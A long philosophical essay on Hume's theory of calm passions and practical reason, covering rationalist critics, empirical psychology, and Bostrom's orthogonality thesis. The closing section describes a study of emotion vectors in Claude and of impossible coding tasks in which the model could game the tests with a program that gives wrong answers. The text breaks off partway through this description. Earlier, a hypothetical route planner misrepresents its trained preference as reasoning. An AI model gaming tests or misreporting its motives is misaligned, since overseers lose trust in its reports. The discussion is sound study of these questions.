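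The other is that, according to his theory, the pleasure or displeasure should be roughly proportional to the strength of the desire. So if a desire is strong enough to keep the student from a party she badly wants to go to, she should feel considerable displeasure when she vividly imagines failing. If she pictures it in detail and feels only mild regret, the rationalist's explanation looks better. Hume himself might not accept this test, since he thought custom could make a passion both strong and calm.

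Nomy Arpaly, who reviewed *Humean Nature* and largely shares its outlook, thinks Sinhababu makes the connection between pleasure and motivation too neat. Some people greatly enjoy daydreaming about things they would never do, even for a large bribe and with no risk of being found out, so pleasure in imagining something is a fallible sign that a person is moved to pursue it. Arpaly also allows that people sometimes act from blind habit, or from emotions and intentions that are not at heart desires. On her view, neither desire nor reason is behind these actions.

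Sinhababu's tests can at most show that a desire is present and how strong it is, and cannot easily show where it came from. A rationalist may accept that the student wants to pass, and that this desire keeps her at her desk, but still say she has it only because she judged that she ought to.

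## Is the general appetite to good a form of practical reason?

The student may want to pass only because she judged that she ought to. One of the calm desires Hume lists, the general appetite to good, seems to work in this way. The instincts on his list, such as benevolence, have particular objects, and people can feel them without asking what is good. But someone with the general appetite to good wants a thing because she believes it good, and stops wanting it if she changes her mind. Rationalists describe practical reason similarly, as the power to see that an end is worth pursuing and to pursue it for that reason. Some scholars have therefore looked to the calm passions for the account of rational ends that Hume's narrow definition of reason seems to exclude.

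How close the resemblance is depends on what Hume meant by "good".

### What the appetite aims at

Hume gives one answer himself. He begins his section on the direct passions by claiming that all passions are founded on pain and pleasure, and that without these there would be no desire or aversion. He later writes of "good and evil, or in other words, pain and pleasure" (T 2.3.9.8). On this reading, judging that something is good means expecting pleasure from it, which is a prediction that reason in the strict sense can make. The appetite is the desire for pleasure that makes people care about the prediction.

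This reading fits the *Treatise* better than it fits Hume's later books. Merivale argues that Hume began as a hedonist about motivation, tracing it to pleasure and pain, but later gave up this view. When Hume discusses the diligent man and the just man in the *Dissertation on the Passions*, he gives them more particular motives and does not mention a general appetite to good.

A second possibility is that the appetite aims at a person's greatest good overall, which would make it a kind of prudence. When Hume complains that metaphysicians recognize only one kind of motive, he seems to identify the calm kind with "the view of the greatest possible good". In the second *Enquiry* he also says that our calm passions rank some objects above others. Ranking goods in this way seems to involve more than wanting them.

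Hume writes of an "appetite to good", not to the greatest good, and he doesn't need to add "greatest" to explain why people prefer larger goods. He says that calm and violent passions alike increase and diminish with the good or evil that causes them (T 2.3.4.1). So a person who calmly wants good will want a large good more than a small one, and will choose the large one if nothing else interferes. Someone who likes money usually takes £20 over £10 without having a separate desire for the largest possible sum.

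On the third reading, the appetite is for good of any kind, meaning whatever a person judges worth having, pleasant or not, for herself or for someone else. The words "consider'd merely as such" suggest this, and so does the regard for the public good in the *Dissertation*. This reading would help rationalists most, because an appetite that had no object of its own and always followed a person's judgment would be hard to tell from practical reason.

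Hume's summary of his theory of the will counts against reading "good" as covering everything people want. He says that we feel a passion when "any good or evil is presented, or any object" that our nature makes apt to excite an appetite (T 2.3.8.13). He would not have needed to mention such objects separately if "good" already included them. This reading also does not fit his account of the instincts. A man who wants revenge is not yet pursuing a good, in Hume's sense, although getting revenge will give him some pleasure.

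In the *Treatise*, the general appetite to good is most probably a desire for pleasure and whatever brings it, which leads us to prefer the greater good when we choose calmly. That makes it less like practical reason than it first seems, because it has its own object and a creature might lack it without being wrong about any fact. A rationalist can still ask why the thought of a future pleasure should need a desire to motivate us.

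### Nagel's motivated desires

Thomas Nagel asked this in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he distinguished desires that simply come over us, such as hunger, from "motivated" desires, which people have because of some prior judgment or reason. A man gets hungry because he lacks food, not because he has considered anything. If he then finds the refrigerator empty and wants to go to the shop, that desire is motivated.

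Hume recognized desires of this sort. He says that when he wills an action as a means to some good, his willing is "only secondary", and that he becomes indifferent to the action once he learns that it will not work (T 2.3.3.7). But he thought that any chain of such desires must begin with a desire that reasoning did not produce. Nagel thought that the chain might begin with a judgment instead.

Philippa Foot, who admired Nagel's argument, used the example of a man who has just had lunch and isn't hungry, but goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. Nagel would agree that the man wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow, because we can say this of anyone who goes shopping for that reason. But the desire is then "only a logically necessary condition" of his acting on the thought of tomorrow's hunger, and Nagel denied that it must also be one of the causes. Whatever explains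 the shopping also explains the desire, and the explanation may just be that the man saw a reason to shop.

If Nagel is right, the general appetite to good may be only a name for the fact that people act on their judgments of good. We could truthfully ascribe it to everyone who ever acted prudently, so Hume's reply about the calm passions would be correct, but it would not explain what moved them. This objection seems more serious than the charge that the reply is ad hoc, because evidence that a desire is present would not answer it.

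Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel* traces the influence of this argument, which takes up little more than a page of Nagel's book. John McDowell wrote in 1978 that when we explain an action by the agent's view of his own interest, the desire we also attribute to him is merely "consequential" on that explanation. Nagel, Foot and McDowell allowed that some desires move people, but Jonathan Dancy, in *Moral Reasons* (1993), treated all desires as consequential, including the desire to do the action itself.

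### Humean replies

Pigden thinks that all of them relied on a bad argument. He sets it out roughly as follows:

1. The man shops because he believes that shopping will keep him from being hungry tomorrow.
2. Anyone who acts on such a belief must, as a matter of what the words mean, want the result.
3. So the man wants not to be hungry tomorrow.
4. So this desire adds nothing to what the first step already told us, and we need not count it among the causes.

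Pigden objects to the last step. By definition, a son has, or once had, parents. We can therefore infer from "John is a son" that John had parents, but nobody concludes that they played no part in producing him. Calling him a son already implies that he had them. In the same way, if acting on a belief always involves wanting the result, then saying that the man acted on his belief already implies that he had a desire, and that desire may be what got him to the shop.

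The comparison shows that Nagel's conclusion doesn't follow, but it doesn't show that a desire moved the man. We know from biology, not from the meaning of "son", that parents produce children, and a Humean needs similar evidence about desires.

When Pigden read the paper at Reading in 2006, philosophers there suggested that Nagel had meant to show only that the concepts of belief and desire do not rule out action on belief alone. Pigden accepts this weaker claim. He thinks a desire is what underlies a set of dispositions. A man who wants to whistle while he works, for example, will also take out his chewing gum and object if someone gags him. So we can imagine a man who shops because he expects to be hungry tomorrow, but who would do nothing else to avoid being hungry. He would be acting on a belief without a desire. Pigden thinks such a man would be psychologically very strange, and that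 his being possible does not show that people are like this.

He also thinks Nagel needs the stronger claim. Nagel wanted to prove that a person who ignores other people's suffering is making some kind of mistake. If human beings cannot act on such a belief without a prior desire, a callous person who lacks that desire cannot do what Nagel says reason requires of him.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, presses Nagel to say what present mental event causes the prudent person to act and, if there is none, why the action happens precisely when it does. Suppose a man has known since breakfast that his refrigerator is empty, but goes to the shop at five. A Humean can say that his desire grew stronger toward evening. But a rationalist can name an event too, because the man may not have thought about it until five.

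These replies concern whether the desire motivates. A rationalist can accept that it does all the motivating and still say that judgment produced it. Sinhababu's answer is the principle that reasoning can give people a new desire only if it starts from a desire they already have. Qu's ice cream example fits this principle, because the person already liked sweet things. Suppose, however, that a woman reasons that a course of treatment would be good for her and so comes to want it. The Humean will probably say that she started with a desire for what was good for her. This is the general appetite to good, and anybody who acts on a judgment of good will seem to have it. The principle may be true, but cases of this kind cannot provide much support for it.

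### Reid's complaint and Hume's evidence

In *The Principles of Action*, part of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), Thomas Reid complained that Hume calls every principle of action in the mind a "passion", although the word ordinarily means an agitation that comes and goes like a storm. Reid recognized two rational principles of action, a regard for one's good on the whole and a sense of duty (*Reid's Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). So he thought Hume had only renamed a principle of reason, and according to Watts's *Reading Hume on the Passions* (2021), he found Hume's denial of such principles hopelessly confused.

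Hume could call the general appetite to good "reason" without much damage to his argument, since he accepts that the word in its popular sense means a calm passion. He needs only the claim that the faculty which judges truth and falsehood does not supply the motive, and he offers several kinds of evidence for it.

People knowingly choose the lesser good, which should not happen if judging something best is the same as being moved towards it. Hume says that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer an acknowledged lesser good than to prefer a greater one (T 2.3.3.6). A trivial good may arouse the stronger desire because of its circumstances, just as a one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds if it hangs at the right point of a lever.

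The appetite also varies with temper, both between people and in the same person at different times (T 2.3.8.13). Two brothers may agree exactly on what an annuity is worth, yet only one may buy it. Their moods may affect whether they buy it, but not their agreement about its value. Rationalists can answer that people also differ in how well they reason, and reason worse when they are tired. This answer is weaker here because the brother who didn't buy made no mistake in his reasoning.

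Hume's third piece of evidence is his argument that facts about causes do not move people who are indifferent to the outcome. This seems right about most facts, but it is less convincing when someone learns that something would be good for *them*, because rationalists deny that anyone can fully accept this and be indifferent.

In the second *Enquiry* Hume asks what besides our calm passions could "pronounce any object eligible", that is, fit for choice. He leaves the question unanswered, as if the answer were obvious. On his view, once reason has found that a thing is useful or pleasant, it has nothing further to discover. A rationalist will say there is a further truth, that the thing is worth choosing. If "good" only means pleasant, Hume does not need that further truth, but he has not shown that there is none.

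### Korsgaard on failing to take the means

Christine Korsgaard replied to Hume's first kind of evidence in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). She accepted that a reason for action must be able to move people, but only insofar as they are rational. Rage, grief, distraction and illness can stop anyone from responding to a reason. An argument is still valid if a tired person accepts its premises and misses its conclusion. Similarly, people can choose what they know to be the lesser good even if prudence is part of reason.

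Pigden objects to arguments of this sort. He imagines a rational mantis from Mars that knows it is wrong to eat human brains and eats them anyway. He says philosophers can call the mantis irrational if they define rationality to include acting on moral beliefs, but then it is irrational only by definition. Korsgaard's point still has some force against Hume, who cannot treat every failure to act on a judgment as proof that judgments have no power to motivate.

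Korsgaard also thought that Hume had overlooked a kind of irrationality. His two cases of an unreasonable passion both involve a false belief, but a person may have no false beliefs, know how to get what she wants, and still not do it. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) describes Howard, a man in his thirties who will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He refuses because he has a horror of injections, not because he secretly wants to die young.

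Hume can easily explain what Howard does. The needle is near and arouses a violent fear, while his death is nearly twenty years off and arouses a much calmer aversion. Hume has more trouble saying that Howard has gone wrong. If Howard's end is whatever he most strongly desires, then his end is to avoid the needle, and he has taken the right means to it. By the same argument, nobody could ever fail to take the means to their ends. If a long life is still Howard's end while he refuses the treatment, something other than the strength of his desire must make it his end. Korsgaard thinks that he made it his end by willing it, and that willing an end commits a person to taking the means. Her argument implies that Hume isn't entitled even to the view many people attribute to him, that reason cannot choose our ends but requires us to take the means to them.

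Some Humeans accept this and say that reason informs people but never requires them to do anything. Hume could also use a standard that Korsgaard's dilemma leaves out, by counting as Howard's end whatever Howard's calm passions prefer when he considers his life in general. Howard then fails to follow his own ranking, and Hume can say so without claiming that reason commands anything. If Howard asks why he should trust the ranking he made calmly over the one he makes in the clinic, Hume can answer that people who follow the calm ranking are usually happier and that others admire them for it. Korsgaard would not be satisfied, because Howard could believe all this and still ask why it should matter to him today.

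### Saving for old age

Suppose a thirty-year-old bookkeeper has calculated that if she saves £100 a month until she is sixty-five, and the money grows by 0.25 per cent a month above inflation, she will have about £74,000 in today's money, of which she will have paid in £42,000. She sincerely judges that this would be the best use of the money, and she has persuaded two friends to start saving. But she feels no inclination to do it herself, and she spends the £100 on evenings out that she enjoys only moderately.

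Hume must say that the bookkeeper is making no mistake. Her sums are right, her belief that saving is best is true, and on his view preferring an acknowledged lesser good is not contrary to reason. He would add that almost nothing thirty-five years away moves people much. But he cannot simply take her word that she has no desire to save. He said the student had a calm desire she failed to recognize, so he should allow that the bookkeeper may have one too, though a weaker one.

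Her behaviour may help. Suppose her employer offers to pay £50 a month into a pension for her, at no cost to her, if she ticks a box on a form. If she ticks it straight away, it looks as if she did want a comfortable old age, though less than she wanted to go out. A rationalist can equally say that her judgment influenced her somewhat, but too little to keep her at home. So the two sides differ only if she leaves the form on her desk for a year and never gets round to ticking the box.

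Hume can say that she has little or no desire for her own distant good, which is unusual but possible. Rationalists can reply that she does not really judge that saving is best. But her arithmetic and her advice to her friends suggest that she does, and a rationalist who insisted otherwise would be denying the judgment to protect a theory, much as Hume's critics accuse him of inventing a passion to protect his. Or they can follow Korsgaard, accept that she makes the judgment, and say that she is irrational in not acting on it. This second reply is better, but it means that no number of people like her could count against the rationalists' view, and they need other evidence that judgment alone ever moves anyone.

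Reid would describe the bookkeeper differently. He thought some motives push us and others only have authority. A hungry dog that leaves its meat alone for fear of a beating has given in to the stronger impulse. But a man may resist his appetite for the sake of an interest too remote to stir any feeling in him. He then has no equal impulse to oppose the appetite and must rely on self-control. So on Reid's view the bookkeeper could fill in the form next Monday because she saw that she ought to, even if she felt nothing.

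If someone saves money, her behaviour won't settle whether the general appetite to good is a form of practical reason. Hume will say that a calm desire moved her, Nagel that she acquired a motivated desire when she saw a reason to save, and Reid that she governed herself.

Some of this disagreement is about words. If everyone accepts that she now wants to save and that thinking about her old age made her want to, it hardly matters whether we call the link between the thought and the desire an appetite or practical reason. Michael Smith accepts something from each side, holding that there is always a desire when someone acts, but also that in a rational person a belief about what she has reason to do can produce one.

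Two substantive questions remain. The first is whether the bookkeeper's judgment would still move her if she lost all her desires but kept her judgment. Hume thinks it would not, and rationalists such as Nagel think it could. Nobody can perform that experiment, though patients who judge well but choose badly after brain damage may come close.

The second question is whether she violates a standard of reason by leaving the form on her desk. Hume can call her foolish and say that she lacks strength of mind, which is a useful quality. Korsgaard thinks the woman fails by a standard she accepted when she judged that saving was best. At sixty-six, living on very little, she may bitterly regret what she did. Hume would count this regret as a passion she did not have at thirty. Nagel would say that she had the same reason to save all along, and now feels it.

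## Psychological evidence on unfelt and misread motives

Hume meant his account of the calm passions to describe how people's minds work, so experiments can count for or against it. It requires that passions people barely feel can still move them, and that people are poor judges of what moved them. It also implies that self-control is a contest between desires, and that someone who kept her judgment but lost all her desires would do nothing.

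### Motives that people hardly feel

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tried to change how much people wanted a drink without changing how they felt. In their first study, 39 undergraduates said how thirsty they were and then sorted faces into male and female. Just before each face, another face with a happy, angry or neutral expression appeared for 16 milliseconds. This is called masking, because the second picture keeps people from noticing the first. When asked later to pick out the hidden faces, the students were right 51.6 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. After eight such trials, they rated their mood, and they poured and drank as much of a lemon-lime drink as they liked. The table gives the researchers' estimates for people well above average in thirst.

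| Hidden faces | Poured (ml) | Drank (ml) | Mood (from −5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 | 12 | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 | 29 | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 | 46 | 1.70 |

Thirsty people drank nearly four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones. Their mood was slightly lower after the happy faces, though chance could easily explain the difference. The faces had no significant effect on people who were not thirsty, so they seem to have strengthened or weakened an existing desire.

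In the second study, 29 students took one sip of the drink. Thirsty students who rated it right away would have paid 38 cents a can after seeing happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones, and a twenty-item mood questionnaire again showed no difference. But when asked how much more they wanted, thirsty students in the happy group said about half a cup, while those in the angry group said only a sip or two. They could therefore report the change in their desire, although they felt no more cheerful or excited. This is close to a calm passion as Garrett describes it, a desire with little agitation. It is less like the case of the student who stays in to revise, since she reports no desire at all.

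The effect was also brief. It disappeared from the price ratings when students filled in the mood questionnaire first, and a second round of faces had no effect in either study. By contrast, the student's desire to pass has to last all evening against a strong competing desire.

The masking method itself has since been questioned. Winkielman and colleagues built on experiments by Murphy and Zajonc (1993), in which hidden smiles and frowns changed how much people liked Chinese characters. Replication Index's *Unconscious Emotions* (2021), a post on a blog about the reliability of published psychology, points out that only 16 people saw the hidden faces in the first of these experiments. All four comparisons were only just significant, which is improbable without some selective reporting. The blogger had also tried and failed to produce similar effects.

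Tsikandilakis, Bali and colleagues (2026), in *Remaking “The Unconscious” Paradigm, Act I*, tested 282 people, adjusting the timing of the faces for each person. When people truly could not tell whether a face had appeared, emotional faces did not change their sweating, heart rate, facial expressions or ratings. With a looser test of invisibility, the faces seemed to have an effect, but only on trials where people saw a face or thought they had. The study did not measure drinking, but it suggests that some of the thirsty students may have glimpsed the smiles.

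Other researchers defend the method. Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer (2025), in *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness?*, found that an angry or sad face shown for 40 milliseconds affected how people classified the next face, even when they could not identify the first. The effect vanished in an experiment in which people also reported after every trial how clearly they had seen the hidden face. They responded much more slowly there, so the extra question may have changed how they did the task. These results concern how quickly people sort faces, not what they want.

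Much of this dispute doesn't affect Hume's claim, because he doesn't need the cause of a desire to be hidden. The student, for example, knows all about her test. An experiment by Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), reported in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior*, is more useful for his purposes. They repeated the drinking task with 50 students, showing some the faces for 10 milliseconds and others for 200, long enough to see them plainly. Both groups drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, and neither reported a change in mood. In a second experiment with 48 students, people also drank more after visible pictures of pleasant things than of unpleasant ones, though this time thirst made no difference. Winkielman and Gogolushko call the conclusion that the faces left people's feelings unchanged "very tentative",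 since a small study can easily miss a small change.

In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (Lamb, Preston and colleagues, 1991), five volunteers who had once injected heroin could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. For a week at a time, the injection contained either a placebo or a fixed dose of morphine. The volunteers did not keep working for the placebo. Four of the five worked for the lowest dose, 3.75 milligrams, although the effects they reported from it were no different from those of the placebo.

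The men in this very small study worked for one injection and not the other, but had not reported feeling whatever made them do so. However, they were reporting on the drug's effects. A man may feel a strong urge to press the lever without knowing that morphine in the last injection caused it. The study is therefore better evidence that people can miss the source of a desire than that they can miss the desire itself.

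Research on addiction also separates desire from pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argue that drugs make addicts want them more and more without liking them any better. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who became addicted reported wanting alcohol more over time but liking it the same amount. This supports Hume's view that a desire can grow stronger without giving more pleasure, but these drinkers could tell that they wanted alcohol.

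A rationalist can accept all these results. Rationalists already agree that desire moves thirsty people and addicts, and the experiments suggest at most that desire can move them with little feeling. The results would challenge rationalism more if the participants had attributed their behaviour to reason.

### What people know about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

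Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people try to explain their own behaviour, they fall back on their ideas about what would plausibly cause it. This gives Hume a second explanation of the student's mistake. If she thinks that sensible people study because they see that they should, she may be applying this theory to herself rather than confusing one faint feeling with another. Hume would then not have to explain how she could misread a feeling that is present to her mind.

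*Stranger than Fiction* (2017) describes several things the shoppers may have been doing. Sylvia's stockings look brightest to her because of their position, so she is wrong about the stockings but right about why she chose them. Roberto does not know what influenced him and makes up an explanation that he believes. Swati thinks the experimenter wants her to justify her choice, and does not try to work out what caused it. The student could be like Swati. If a friend asks why she stayed in and she says she ought to revise, she may be justifying her decision, and her answer may be true whatever her motive was.

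Critics have long thought that Nisbett and Wilson claimed too much. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use the stocking experiment to discredit introspection are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. Many sceptics forget this limit, according to *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*.

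That limit is awkward for Hume, who thinks the student makes two mistakes. The first is about why she stayed in, which is the kind of error Nisbett and Wilson describe. The second is her claim that she had no desire to revise, but on their view she should be fairly reliable about that.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people's knowledge of how they make choices in five studies with 1,144 participants. In the main studies, each person made 100 choices between two rental homes, or two films, that differed in nine ways. They then reported how much each feature had influenced their choices and whether they had used shortcuts, such as going by a single feature. The researchers calculated each feature's actual influence from the choices.

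People did well, with an average correlation between what they reported and what their choices revealed of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films (1 is a perfect match). They were less accurate about the shortcuts. Other participants, who saw all of someone's choices and earned money for describing them correctly, did worse than the person who had made the choices. This suggests that people were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. A sample of decision scientists had predicted that people would be less accurate.

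These results make it harder for Hume to say that people are generally bad at knowing what moved them. But the participants had the features in front of them and chose deliberately, which is when one would expect people to know their own minds. The study also gives rationalists only limited support. If a woman says that the kitchen mattered most to her, she has told us what she gave weight to, but her report doesn't show whether she desired a good kitchen or judged it worth having. The student may be just as accurate when she says that the test mattered more to her than the party. Hume and the rationalists can both agree with her, since they disagree only about whether the test's mattering to her consists in a desire or a judgment.

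*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) considers the idea that people miss some of their mental processes because they aren't attending to them, much as viewers counting passes in a ball game can miss a person in a gorilla suit. If so, training might help people notice these processes, but those who report more accurately afterwards may only have become better at guessing. One way to check is to use training that teaches nothing about the process in question, such as mindfulness meditation. If many people in the student's position began to notice a desire to revise after such a course, Hume's claim would have some of the independent evidence it lacks.

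### Is calmness a sign of reason?

Hume thinks people judge a motive to be reason partly because it is unemotional. Fetterman and Robinson (2013), in *Do You Use Your Head or Follow Your Heart?*, found something like this in eight studies with 725 participants. They asked people whether they located the self in the head or the heart. Those who chose the head described themselves as rational, logical and rather cold towards others. So people connect coolness with reason, as Hume supposed, though a rationalist can say that those who chose the head described themselves correctly.

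However, people don't always see emotion as opposed to reason. For *Data versus Spock* (2018), 630 undergraduates did a stressful, timed reasoning task and answered questions about emotion. Overall, they thought that emotion helps more than it hinders, and those who held this view most strongly reasoned better.

Both studies concern people's views of themselves or of emotion in general, but Hume's claim is about how people identify a motive. An experimenter could test this claim by describing two people who make the same choice and give the same explanation, one calmly and the other in tears, and asking observers which one acted from reason. If most observers picked the calm one, they would be judging by calmness, but Hume's claim also requires that their judgment be mistaken.

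### Self-control in dieters

In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned the brains of dieters who were deciding which foods to eat. The dieters also rated each food for taste and healthiness. *Can we have a second helping?* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes the results and reports a repeat of the experiment.

Hare and his colleagues focused on two parts of the frontal lobes. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down in the middle, seemed to reflect how much a person valued a food. This activity followed both taste and healthiness in dieters who often resisted tempting food, but only taste in the others. The left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up and to the side, was more active when self-control succeeded. The researchers concluded that it brings long-term goals into the first region's calculation of value.

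The dorsolateral region could easily be taken for reason governing appetite. But when Scholz and colleagues tested 80 dieters in the Netherlands, they again found the value signal, including the difference between the two groups, but no strong support for the role of the dorsolateral region. The groups they compared were uneven, because only 15 of the 80 showed self-control in at least half of the choices that called for it. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* (2021), published a year earlier, had found that both regions matter. It suggests that the dorsolateral region may itself represent the value of a food when the ventromedial one continues to respond to taste, and that the effects of this self-regulation do not last once people stop attending to their goal.

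Many researchers now describe self-control as an ordinary choice in which people add up what matters to them:

value = (weight of taste × taste) + (weight of health × healthiness)

Suppose two dieters both rate a slice of cake 2 for taste and −2 for healthiness, and both give taste a weight of 1. The first gives health a weight of 0.4, so the cake is worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 to him, and he eats it. The second gives health a weight of 1.2, so it is worth 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 to her, and she turns it down. She likes cake as much as he does but cares more about her health.

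This picture fits Hume's view. The second dieter has what he called strength of mind, at least about cake, and she needs no separate power to subdue her appetite. But neither the formula nor the brain scans explain why health has the weight it does. A rationalist can say that health gained weight because she judged it important. Nagel and Korsgaard could accept the whole model with that explanation. The model fits Reid's view less well, since he thought self-control could resist an appetite without an equal opposing impulse.

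### Judgment without motivation

People with damage to the ventromedial region may judge an act to be right without being moved to do it. The philosopher Adina Roskies cited such patients to argue against motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is to some extent moved to do it. As *Scratching the structure of moral agency* (2023) explains, these patients use moral words and appear to make sincere moral judgments, but they have difficulty acting on those judgments and seem to lack the usual emotional responses.

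Their judgment may not really survive. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (2012) reports that patients with this damage are more likely than other people to approve of harming one person to benefit a greater number. Healthy people whose skin shows a stronger emotional response to such dilemmas are less likely to approve, and the patients show no such response before approving. So the damage seems to change what they think is right as well as how they act. We should expect this on Hume's own theory of morals, since he thought moral judgments depend on feeling. But moral judgments are therefore a poor test of his theory of motivation, because anything that removes the feeling is likely to alter the judgment too. A judgment about one's own savings might be a better test.

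Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex does not remove motivation completely. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024) reports an experiment in which 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people chose between resting and making a physical effort to earn rewards for themselves or another person. The ventromedial patients earned less and used less force when someone else would benefit. But those whose damage was towards the side of the region were more helpful than patients with damage elsewhere. The experiment measured what people did but not what they thought they ought to do, so those who chose to rest may have seen nothing wrong with it.

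Some of these patients may also fail to understand what other people feel. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, investigated whether these patients lack the motivation to empathize or the ability. If a patient neglects his wife because he cannot tell that she is unhappy, Hume and the rationalists will both attribute his behaviour to ignorance.

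If some patients do judge as well as ever but are no longer moved to act, that would refute motivational internalism. It would not refute Korsgaard's view, because she can count brain damage, along with grief and illness, among the things that stop people from responding to a reason. Evidence against Hume would be a patient who had lost every desire that bore on the matter, but still judged that she ought to act and did so.

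## Could an AI's steady pursuit of a goal be mistaken for reason?

An AI system can reason well and, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing. If it also pursues a goal steadily, it may look like the agent Hume's critics need, one that acts from reason without passion. A follower of Hume would answer that skill in reasoning does not explain where the goal came from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds a similar view of AI, but he does not discuss calm passions. Extending Hume's diagnosis of the student to machines is an inference from Hume's account, and neither Bostrom nor the experimenters discussed below make it.

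### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. So a highly intelligent machine might have no aim except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

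Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which systems are possible, not which are likely or easy to build.

Bostrom says that Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis by answering an objection to it. Someone might argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to hold certain beliefs, for instance about what is good, and that these beliefs would give it certain motives. The objection fails if beliefs alone cannot motivate, as Bostrom reads Hume.

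But he does not want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires.

A rationalist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man would be irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning. A rationalist can likewise say that the sand counter is very intelligent but not fully rational.

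*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values cannot be separated so completely. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence has values built into it. This is plausible about animals, and Hume could agree with much of it, since he thought we would not care what causes what if we were indifferent to both the causes and the effects. But the argument shows at most that an intelligent creature needs some values. It would count against Bostrom only if intelligence required particular ones.

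Where a machine's goals come from affects how far people should trust them. According to Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?*, followers of Immanuel Kant think that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge, while Hume's view prevails in popular debate about very intelligent machines. Someone who agrees with the Kantians may expect a cleverer machine to have better goals. Even this would not guarantee our safety, according to the essay, because rational machines might converge on values that give people no importance.

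### Three mistakes about a machine

Suppose a haulage firm uses an AI system to plan its lorries' routes. Training has given the system a strong preference for routes that save fuel, even when they make deliveries late. It never wavers, and when the manager asks why it chooses these routes, it writes politely and at length that saving fuel is the only rational aim for a route planner.

The manager may infer from this composure and consistency that reason requires the system's goal, and that any competent planner would share it. On Hume's account, people make a similar mistake when they say that the diligent man works "from reason."

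The system's own explanation may also be false, since it presents a trained preference as the conclusion of an argument, much as the student presents her desire to pass. Hume's account explains her mistake by saying that a quiet desire feels like reasoning, but this does not work for a system that feels nothing. The system may instead have learned from human writing that people defend their aims with arguments.

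The manager's deputy would make the opposite mistake if he said that the system loves saving fuel, when it only calculates which route has the lowest total. Bostrom warns against this habit, giving the example of a driver who says that his car "really didn't want to start this morning". He also doubts the term "AI drives", because it suggests that something tugs at a machine as psychological drives tug at people. He remarks that we would not normally say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, though most people have good reason to do it.

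Hume would say that a calm aversion to trouble moves people to fill in their tax returns, so a person can have a desire without noticing any tug. Whether the deputy is wrong depends on what a desire is. The system has one on a dispositional account, but on Hume's account it has one only if it feels something.

### Desperation behind composed reasoning

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have shown that something like an emotion can change what a model does without appearing in what it writes. Claude is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it represents text internally as long lists of numbers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in those numbers that correspond to emotions.

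The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 very short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity on each story, leaving out the opening, where the emotion might not yet be apparent. They averaged the activity over all the stories for one emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns that were prominent in neutral text. The result was a direction in the model's activity characteristic of that emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

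These vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user claimed to have taken larger and larger doses of the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

The researchers then gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to write a program that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model could admit failure or cheat. The numbers in most of the test lists were evenly spaced, like 1, 2, 3, so a program could check a few of them, assume that the rest followed the pattern, and use a formula. This program would pass the tests but give wrong totals for other lists.

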